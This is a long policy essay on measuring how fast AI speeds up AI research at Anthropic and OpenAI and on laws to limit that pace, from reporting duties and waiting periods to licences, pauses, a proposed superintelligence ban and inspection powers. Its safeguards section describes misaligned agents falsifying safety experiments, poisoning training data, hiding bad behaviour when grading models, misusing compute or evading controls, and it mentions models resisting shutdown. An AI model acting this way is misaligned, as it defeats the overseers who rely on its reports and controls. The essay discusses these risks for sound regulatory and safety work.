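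The most important dispute may be about the other baseline in the policy, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The factor is 1.9 if this means the old trend, and 1.61 if it means what the company could achieve today with its larger staff but no AI. The first meaning fits the policy better, because the policy has a separate condition about the cause of the doubling, which would hardly be necessary if the baseline already excluded every other cause. But a company's lawyers could argue for the second, so a statute should state plainly which one it means.

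An expected doubling also meets the policy's threshold. Zinner reported that this is how Anthropic could tell investors in November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic had shown METR forecasts of how a future model would perform, but redacted the details. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to warn investors about anything that may affect its business, so it may announce a crossing on weaker evidence than a regulator would want. The announcement is still evidence against the company's earlier statements that it had not yet reached the threshold.

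### Anthropic's February and August risk reports

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and thought it did not support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey used as part of the evidence had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that the way Anthropic framed the questions could have influenced the replies. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no".

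METR also objected to the report's reasoning, which treated full automation as the danger and overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in important areas and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

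By August the margin was much smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was less confident in that rating because models had nearly mastered its best tests.

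According to Brinsa, the unpublished version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". However, the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

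Both statements were true, but an official who read only the public report could have concluded that there was time to wait, while one who knew the figure was 1.97 would have started preparing. A law should therefore require companies to report the estimate and its range, because an accurate yes-or-no answer can still leave the regulator unprepared.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR kept control of its conclusions in November, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence the public could see. Bot Mutiny lists some of what the company withheld, including estimates of how fast its algorithms were improving, important intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks. METR could at least disclose that the missing material mattered, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than they should.

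Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. Since METR fears a faster industry, this is a serious reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator that can protect secrets.

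McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate company report on how Anthropic measured up to its own policy. His agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data, but it does not replace an independent check, because he also had access to material that outsiders did not.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached a conclusion, so the main public figure is the company's own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development in one week of July, and about 12% of the part that AI agents used.

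METR disclosed two weaknesses of its own. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also recognised that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. An inspector with a legal right of entry could criticise redactions without that risk.

### Anthropic's automation index

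Companies have also begun to publish how much research work AI does. This is easier to measure than progress, but less directly related to what a speed limit is meant to control.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's work into six levels, AL0 to AL5, using a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At AL0, no AI is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, no person is involved. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

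That growth is remarkable, but Claude's 26% share of the work does not measure how much faster the work gets done. By Amdahl's law, if the index measured shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI's help with the other 74% could speed it up further, but the index gives no figure for how much time that help saves, and Slack messages may not show it.

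Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI. A model might rate its own contribution too generously. An inspector could test for this by having people rate a sample of the same records and comparing their ratings with the model's.

### OpenAI's research reports

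In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that they answered 72% of technical questions successfully and succeeded in 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models.

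These differences make the average hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand to agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of what researchers delegate, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents have not improved. An official should ask for results on a fixed mix of tasks.

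The amount of agent work has grown even faster. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) put the median researcher's use at more than $600 a day by mid-August, at OpenAI's customer prices. By October, daily use was $2,400 for the median researcher and about $23,000 or more for the heaviest tenth of users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such measures of activity do not by themselves show that science is progressing faster. For example, experiments per researcher rose as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, became more widely used, but the supply of computing grew at the same time.

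Researchers' accounts of where ideas come from are more informative. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. If such contributions became common, AI would be taking over work that has so far kept people in charge of the research. But these accounts are recollections about a few ideas, and people may disagree about who came up with an idea in a conversation.

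OpenAI also measured model progress with an internal version of Epoch's index. According to iXBT, OpenAI's version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. The first rate is about 1.17 times the second, but the figures cover different periods and come from different organisations, so the ratio is not a proper estimate of OpenAI's acceleration. The comparison does show how much agent use can grow while the measured pace of progress changes only modestly.

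In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for broader scepticism because tests favour tidy problems that a computer can mark, whereas work inside companies is messier. On OpenAI's real tasks, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a high test score means an AI can replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, because AI can speed up model-building while still failing at many long tasks.

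### Why staff surveys mislead

People who work with AI every day can badly misjudge how much it helps, as METR found in a trial published in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results.

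Outside experts were no better. Economists had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning specialists by 38%.

The slowdown result is out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. The trial also covered only one kind of work. METR later ran a longer follow-up, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data on how AI speeds up software developers. The gap between the programmers' impressions and the recorded times is still relevant, because better models don't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

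Anthropic's staff polls have this weakness and several others. Employees voted by adding emoji reactions to a Slack message, so colleagues could presumably see one another's votes. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer. Employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain for October, which according to The Indian Express was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

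Even an accurate answer would be about one person's work, not the company's progress. An engineer who does half of a project 12 times as fast, and the rest at the old speed, finishes it only 1.85 times as fast. The extra output may also be less valuable. Someone who runs ten experiments in a day instead of one makes less than ten times the progress if the first was the most promising. All ten may also have to wait for the same chips.

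Records of output don't depend on people's memories, but they don't measure how valuable the output is. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that each line was as useful and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with him. That assumption may well be wrong, because models can easily produce long code.

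OpenAI asked its staff more concrete questions. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its members, to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024. That comparison closely follows OpenAI's definition of "High" capability in self-improvement. The result suggests that the company may have reached that level, but the preferences of 28 people are weak evidence for a legal finding. A trial that randomly gave some teams an older model would provide much stronger evidence.

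### Signs of a bad measurement

An official will seldom be able to repeat a company's analysis from the beginning, but several signs should prompt further questions:

- The company claims that progress is "twice as fast" without naming the earlier period or explaining whether it means the old rate or today's rate without AI.
- The figures stop at the latest public model, although employees are already using a newer one.
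- Leaving out a single model, or moving the start date by a month or two, changes the answer substantially.
- The stated range is narrower than the spread of results from other reasonable methods.
- Models score close to the maximum on the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.
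- The number of survey answers does not match the number of people asked, or the company will not provide the questions.
- Spending, lines of code or hours of agent work have risen sharply, but the company offers no evidence that its models are improving faster.
- The company reports only that it is below the threshold, and gives no estimate.
- A check that the company had agreed to disappears from the final report without an explanation.

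None of these signs proves that a company has crossed a threshold or tried to hide it. METR's own assessment shows a few of them, which METR disclosed. An official should worry more about a report that gives a precise figure without explaining how it could be wrong.

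## Choosing what happens when the threshold is crossed

A measurement as uncertain as METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace can justify requiring a report from the company, but it can hardly justify halting the company's research. A law therefore needs to include several responses of increasing severity and state which finding triggers each one.

| Response | What the developer must do | When the duty ends |
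|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the government what it has found | When the developer falls below the threshold |
| Added safeguards | Meet set conditions while research continues | When the developer falls below the threshold |
| Waiting period | Keep a new model out of AI research for a fixed time | Automatically, unless an agency extends it |
| Licence | Get permission before it proceeds | When the licence expires or officials withdraw it |
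| Pause | Stop improving its models | When the government has set new rules |
| Ban | Never build the forbidden system | Only if the legislature repeals the law |

### Reporting

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four minimum safeguards for companies that hand much of their research to AI. It grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants and has authors from American, Chinese and Canadian organisations.

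One of the four is a duty to report. Developers should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that appears or grows because AI has sped up their research. This includes risks from models that nobody outside the company uses. Officials could also test internal models continuously and interview technical staff.

Reporting is meant to reduce "adaptation lag", in which models improve faster than governments and safety teams can respond. It is a small burden, since a false alarm wastes only some staff time. But a report protects nobody if officials cannot act on it. Clymer and colleagues accept that governments may need new powers to intervene quickly, so a reporting duty belongs in a law that also contains stronger responses.

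They would want this duty in place by the time AI agents could gain catastrophic abilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing that frontier developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They define catastrophic abilities as the power to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

No official could safely test for this, because the most direct way to prove it would be to let it happen. The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A legislator would do better to require reports at the early-warning level of 1.5 times the baseline.

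Amodei would regulate without waiting for a speed-up. His November 2026 essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the first principle would require developers to assess the risks of every new frontier model before training it or using it internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public, but could limit sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators.

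### Added safeguards

The other three safeguards let research continue under conditions. Two of them should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

OpenAI may be close to the threshold. In its staff survey, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the company's coding agents, though losing part of a team is different from losing half of a company's researchers.

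The first safeguard is that staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its models, tests them and makes them safe, even if AI does the work. A misaligned agent could falsify a safety experiment, plant harmful aims in training data, or fail to report bad behaviour when grading another model. People therefore have to inspect the data and the experimental code, and they should not let an AI judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI.

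Second, the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. It could monitor the agents and limit how much computing each experiment may use. It also needs a plan for cutting off agents that behave suspiciously and, if necessary, shutting them down. Staff at OpenAI let a test continue after a monitoring alert, so a law should also specify who must act on alerts.

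The last safeguard is strong protection against the theft of models and other critical software, whether by well-funded hackers, disloyal employees or the AI systems themselves. Clymer and colleagues apply it at the same late threshold as reporting, because a stolen model that can improve itself may become far more dangerous after it leaves the company.

These measures guard against sabotage however fast research moves, but people may be unable to understand the work of thousands of agents. A regulator could check whether they do by asking engineers to explain, without help from AI, why the company chose certain training data or changed a safety test. If the engineers could not, the company would have to slow its research until they could keep up. The duty to understand would therefore limit the speed of research without anyone having to calculate a speed-up factor.

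A developer must start preparing before it crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most of these practices would take more than two years to get ready.

### A waiting period

A waiting period is a fixed time during which a new model may not be used to build more capable models. People would use the time to study the new model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

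Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number of problems is not a measure of their severity, but it suggests that a developer can make good use of extra time.

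This rule is attractive because it is automatic. Officials do not have to prove that a model is dangerous before the period begins, and the developer knows when it is due to end. The rule also does little harm if AI turns out to be weak at research, because keeping it out of the laboratory for three months would then change little.

How much it slows a fast developer depends on what that developer does in the meantime. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a new model generation, and each generation helps build the next in 25% less time. The second takes 90 days, the third 67.5 and the fourth about 51. The company finishes four generations in the first year and a fifth on day 366.

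Now suppose a rule requires each generation to take at least 90 days. The company finishes only three in the first year, and the delay soon grows. The ninth generation arrives on day 840 instead of day 444.

A waiting period can delay the next generation of models by less than its full length, because older models can keep working. The company finishes its first new model on day 120 and has to keep it out of research until day 210. During the wait, the previous model works on the second generation at three-quarters of the new model's speed. By day 210 it has done 75% of the work, and the new model completes the rest in 22.5 days. The 90-day wait therefore delays the second generation by only 22.5 days.

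| Generation | Day finished with no rule | Day finished with a 90-day floor | Day finished with a 90-day wait and older models at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 233 |
| 3 | 278 | 300 | 323 |
| 4 | 328 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 366 | 480 | 446 |
| 6 | 395 | 570 | 493 |
| 7 | 416 | 660 | 531 |
| 8 | 432 | 750 | 561 |
| 9 | 444 | 840 | 587 |

The last column assumes that the company always uses the best model whose wait is over, and that its starting model needed no wait. The company finishes three generations in the first year under either rule. After that, the waiting period becomes much weaker than the floor, because the models whose wait is over can build successors faster and faster. Once a model that can build a successor in 38 days has completed its 90-day wait, the company can produce a new generation every 38 days.

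The example's numbers are invented, and real generations also need chips and training time, which no model can shorten at will. But the example helps explain an objection from Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him calling Amodei's waiting periods "too fast". He says the proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, and that none of them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. On the example's assumptions, Anthropic's 14 days would delay the second generation by three and a half days.

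Amodei might reply that an agency could extend the wait, and that another of his principles would let the government block a model's internal use altogether. But an agency may notice the acceleration too late, so legislators could make the wait lengthen automatically whenever the gap between generations falls below a set number of days.

They could also start with a longer wait. AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the example, the company would then finish five generations by day 600, instead of nine with the 90-day wait. The group adds that the public would probably get each model before the company used it for research, which would give society longer to respond.

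Readers of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends, since developers keep adjusting a model after the main run. A law could restart the clock whenever further training raised a model's test scores by more than a set amount. One reader also feared that new abilities would build up without real-world evidence of how the models behave. The rule need not cause this, because the company could still test its newest model and release it to customers.

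### A licence

If officials do nothing, a developer may proceed under a waiting period but not under a licence. To get a licence, the developer has to show that it meets the conditions, which makes sense because it knows its model better than anyone else does.

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of ability and be able to withdraw their licences. In September, senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced models.

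New York's *Assembly Bill A8195*, the "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act", never left committee. A bill in the 2023–24 U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain chips and rented computing power, but it did not become law.

Amodei's second principle comes close to licensing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological and cyber dangers and for loss of control. The government could then block a model's training, internal use or release, but only through a defined administrative process. If the company may proceed until officials object, this power is closer to a veto than to licensing.

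A licensing body would need a standard for refusing a license. The AI Futures Project proposes having independent assessors estimate the existential risk from each company's operations, and forbidding any company to exceed a limit such as 1% a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, or use a less efficient but safer design to stay within the limit.

That limit is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about 42%. The group compares its figure with the US aviation standard for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour. It offers 1% as an example of what the United States might achieve alone, and warns that even this could be extremely difficult.

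Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work at the same organisation, doubt that case-by-case approval can work. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future, and that companies might continue to take the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval".

In principle, a licensing body should refuse a licence whenever it cannot judge the risk, but that would be hard to do when a refusal might cost a company billions of dollars. The body would be in a stronger position if the law also contained limits that require less judgment, such as a minimum age for models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such limits are cruder than a good risk assessment, but they are harder for a company to manipulate and for a government to use against a company it dislikes.

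### A pause, whole or partial

A pause stops developers from improving their models until the government has something better in place. The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing it by requiring companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies could keep earning money, and auditors would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment. However, companies could stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

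The case for a pause is strongest when officials discover a serious danger and have no other rules ready. The main worry is that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, which might be more dangerous than the gradual progress it replaced. An essay on the Effective Altruism forum, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, raises the possibility that companies would keep accumulating chips during the pause. If a developer's computing power tripled every year, a two-year pause would leave it with nine times as much for its next training run. A government could reduce this danger by limiting chip purchases or lifting the pause in stages.

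A partial pause would also help. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It forecasts that these fixed shares would slow progress mostly at lower levels of ability, but it thinks extra time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. The nine-month rule does better here because it has a larger effect when progress is fast.

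Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress propose a similar shift of resources, but only if research crosses a threshold for severe risk. They want the government to then encourage companies to move computing and staff into useful applications, safer models and defences against attack. This would restrict the risky research without leaving the chips idle. The plan is less detailed about what would happen if a company ignored the incentives, so a legislator who feared runaway progress would want a compulsory limit as a backup.

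IFP advises preparing now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by Noahpinion, lists its proposed measures, which are meant to do little harm if the risks turn out to be low. They include making automated research more transparent and building up the government's ability to understand it. Fist and Khan warn that, without preparation, politicians might react to a crisis with a badly designed law, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. The ban would slow research but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

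People also disagree about when to pause. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. The members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and the members disagree about whether such limits would be worthwhile now.

They believe the US government could impose limits today. One reader replied that no existing law clearly allows this, and estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Even after a quick vote, the government would still have to write the rules, which is a good reason to settle the terms of a pause before anyone needs it.

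### A ban

A ban forbids a system no matter how careful its developer is. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and also impose a pause until a new cabinet-level department had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

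Sanders argues that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator, and that a few chief executives should not write the rules for humanity's future. Casar adds that people must not build AI too powerful for them to control. He says in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans".

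The case for a ban is strongest if a superintelligent system would be impossible to restrain, because the developer would have no chance to correct a mistake. A waiting period would only postpone such a system, and a licensing body might approve it in error. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that employees at several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

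The bill's biggest problem is its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That might already describe models on the market. Their press release sets a higher bar, including only systems that exceed human performance across most domains.

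The summary also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a developer might be liable for an ability its model does not yet have. A second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to the harm the sponsors fear, but it is very hard to test for.

A court would need a clear definition of the crime before sending an engineer to prison for 20 years. Legislators could keep the ban but define it by conduct, for example by forbidding a company to let AI design a successor without a person's approval. This rule would address Casar's concern about AI replacing human researchers, and people could know whether they were breaking the law. It would not stop humans from building a superintelligence, so the sponsors would probably consider it incomplete.

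The bill's pause has a different weakness, because it ends when the new department finishes its rules. President Trump, who would choose the department's head, told the United Nations that he wants to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His appointee could quickly approve weak rules and end the pause, while a successor less friendly to AI could delay the rules for years. The law would therefore need minimum standards and a deadline.

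### What delay could cost

Fist and Khan list new cures and plentiful robotic labour among the benefits that slower progress could postpone. If a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed it by 90 days would lead to almost 25,000 preventable deaths.

With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by three in a million would save roughly the same number of lives on average. Anyone who gives even slight weight to the surveys of AI researchers will find that trade clearly worthwhile. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk, and the calculation depends on the company using the 90 days to make its models safer. If it does not, the delay harms patients without reducing the risk.

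A narrow rule can avoid much of this downside. During a waiting period on AI research, a hospital or drug company could still use the new model. Fist and Khan argue that moving resources from internal AI research to applications could even spread the benefits faster. That is plausible for treatments that today's models can help discover, but not for those that need a much stronger model.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a broader objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, whose main harms resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban with a vague definition, but a much weaker one to a 90-day wait, which a legislature could repeal after a few years with little lost.

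Safety research could also suffer. Researchers need access to the newest models to find out how these models deceive people, and they may also want to use them as research tools. Without an exception for safety research, the law will slow the work that the delay is meant to allow, but a broad exception would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from other research.

The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of the research they count as safety work. A company that used this exemption to make its models more capable would then be paying for research that also benefited its rivals. But companies would be reluctant to run the most realistic experiments if publishing them exposed trade secrets. The group would start with 5% of computing, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25% if the system worked.

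Restrictions may also concentrate power in the companies that can comply. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out competitors. He adds that Amodei offers no way to control the officials who could switch AI off. Hot Air, whose tone is partisan, claims that many of the likely auditors have ties to Anthropic. A law should require all auditors to disclose such ties.

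Charlie Bullock of LawAI is similarly suspicious because of Anthropic's lobbying. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophe. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong laws in practice. Legislators can take the proposals seriously without trusting the company, because a rule can be good whatever its author's motives.

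Leaving companies alone could concentrate power too. Fist and Khan note that developers already appear to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress accelerated, the gap between a company's models and everyone else's could become much larger. A rule that kept new models out of internal research but allowed their release would narrow that gap. A licence that only two or three companies could obtain might widen it, especially if the government stopped accepting new applicants.

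### Matching the response to the evidence

The more disruptive a response is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Reporting and the added safeguards could begin at 1.5 times the baseline, since they are worth having even if the measurement is wrong. A waiting period could begin at twice the baseline, and a developer would have to show that it is below that level to avoid one. The waiting period should cover every model the developer uses for research, and it should grow longer if new generations of models keep arriving faster.

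Speed alone should not justify a pause. Officials might also have to show that agents had evaded the company's controls, or that its staff could no longer explain how they trained its models. The ban is best reserved for companies that let AI build a successor without human decisions, whatever the measured pace.

The milder measures also have a better chance of passing Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs that compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win majorities that large. A strong independent law on AI would be much harder to pass, even though four in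 five Americans want safety rules that might slow development.

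## Arranging inspection and enforcement

A rule on self-improvement governs work inside a company, where customers and officials normally cannot see it. The attacks of summer 2026 also began in this kind of internal work. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, blame badly designed experiments and want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research. They cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. Inspectors would still need access to the company, but a protocol would give them something definite to check, such as whether a test environment really has no route to the internet.

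### What an authority needs

The law should give inspectors a right of entry, because an inspector who enters by invitation has to leave when the company asks. In the United States, this right has to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although they don't need evidence of a crime to get one. Courts make exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. Congress could try to add frontier AI to these trades, but giving inspectors a quick way to get warrants would be legally safer.

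Inspectors at an AI company need access to the models its staff are using, including unreleased ones, and to the logs of what those models did. Suppose the law requires a named employee to approve the design of each new model. An inspector could check whether the approval came before training began, and then ask the employee to explain the design. The company should store the model logs where its own AI agents cannot alter them.

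Inspection requires people who can read training code and recognise a misleading test result. Few governments employ many such people, and frontier developers pay them far more than governments do. An authority can hire outside evaluators for part of the work, but it needs enough in-house expertise to tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

Employees often know about a problem long before an inspector does. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but its main protections cover only those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. An engineer who sees colleagues approving a successor model's training code without reading it might not be covered. A stronger law would protect every employee and contractor, and let them show confidential documents to the regulator.

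The authority also has to be able to stop work quickly. Suppose evaluators take 30 days to test a model and three days to report a danger, officials take two weeks to decide what to do, and a judge takes two more to issue an order. The model could keep doing research for those 61 days. If the company needed 90 days to build the successor, it would have finished about two-thirds of the work.

A law could instead let officials halt a particular activity immediately, for up to 14 days, while a judge decides whether the halt should continue. American courts already issue temporary restraining orders on a similar timetable. The company would get a hearing, and its research would be paused while it waited.

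Legislators must also decide what happens if officials miss a deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed authority will approve almost everything, but if it counts as refusal, the authority could stop a company indefinitely without giving a reason. For AI research above the threshold, the law could extend the wait once and then let the company ask a court to order a decision.

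### Who controls the inspection

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. To evaluate a model, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access or ignores one of these requirements risks the same fine as one with inadequate safeguards.

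The AI Act's articles on these models do not mention searching a developer's offices, and they probably do not cover a model used only inside the company. The Commission could therefore learn a lot about a released model while knowing little about the internal model that helped to build it.

California relies on the risk assessments and incident reports that SB 53 requires. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general enforces the law. The maximum penalty of $1 million per breach is small compared with Europe's 3% of turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

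California provides for a registry of auditors, which should make it easier to check who does the work, but a registry alone does not give anyone a right to enter a company. Illinois requires annual audits, so an auditor has to examine a developer even when nobody has reported a problem. A year is a long gap, though, because a company that doubles the pace at which it improves its models would make progress between audits that used to take two years.

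On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company committed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to see that the company fixes any problems (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

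According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor and the companies have not agreed on a single testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company could pass even if its controls allowed a model to build a successor without review. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

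Embedded evaluators come closest to continuous inspection. If one had been working at OpenAI in May and June 2026, they might have learned of the warnings that staff missed before the Hugging Face attack. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI has made a similar announcement, but Zvi Mowshowitz describes it cautiously in his newsletter, calling the evaluators "somewhat embedded" in *AI #195* and referring to "at least some form" of the practice in *AI #197*.

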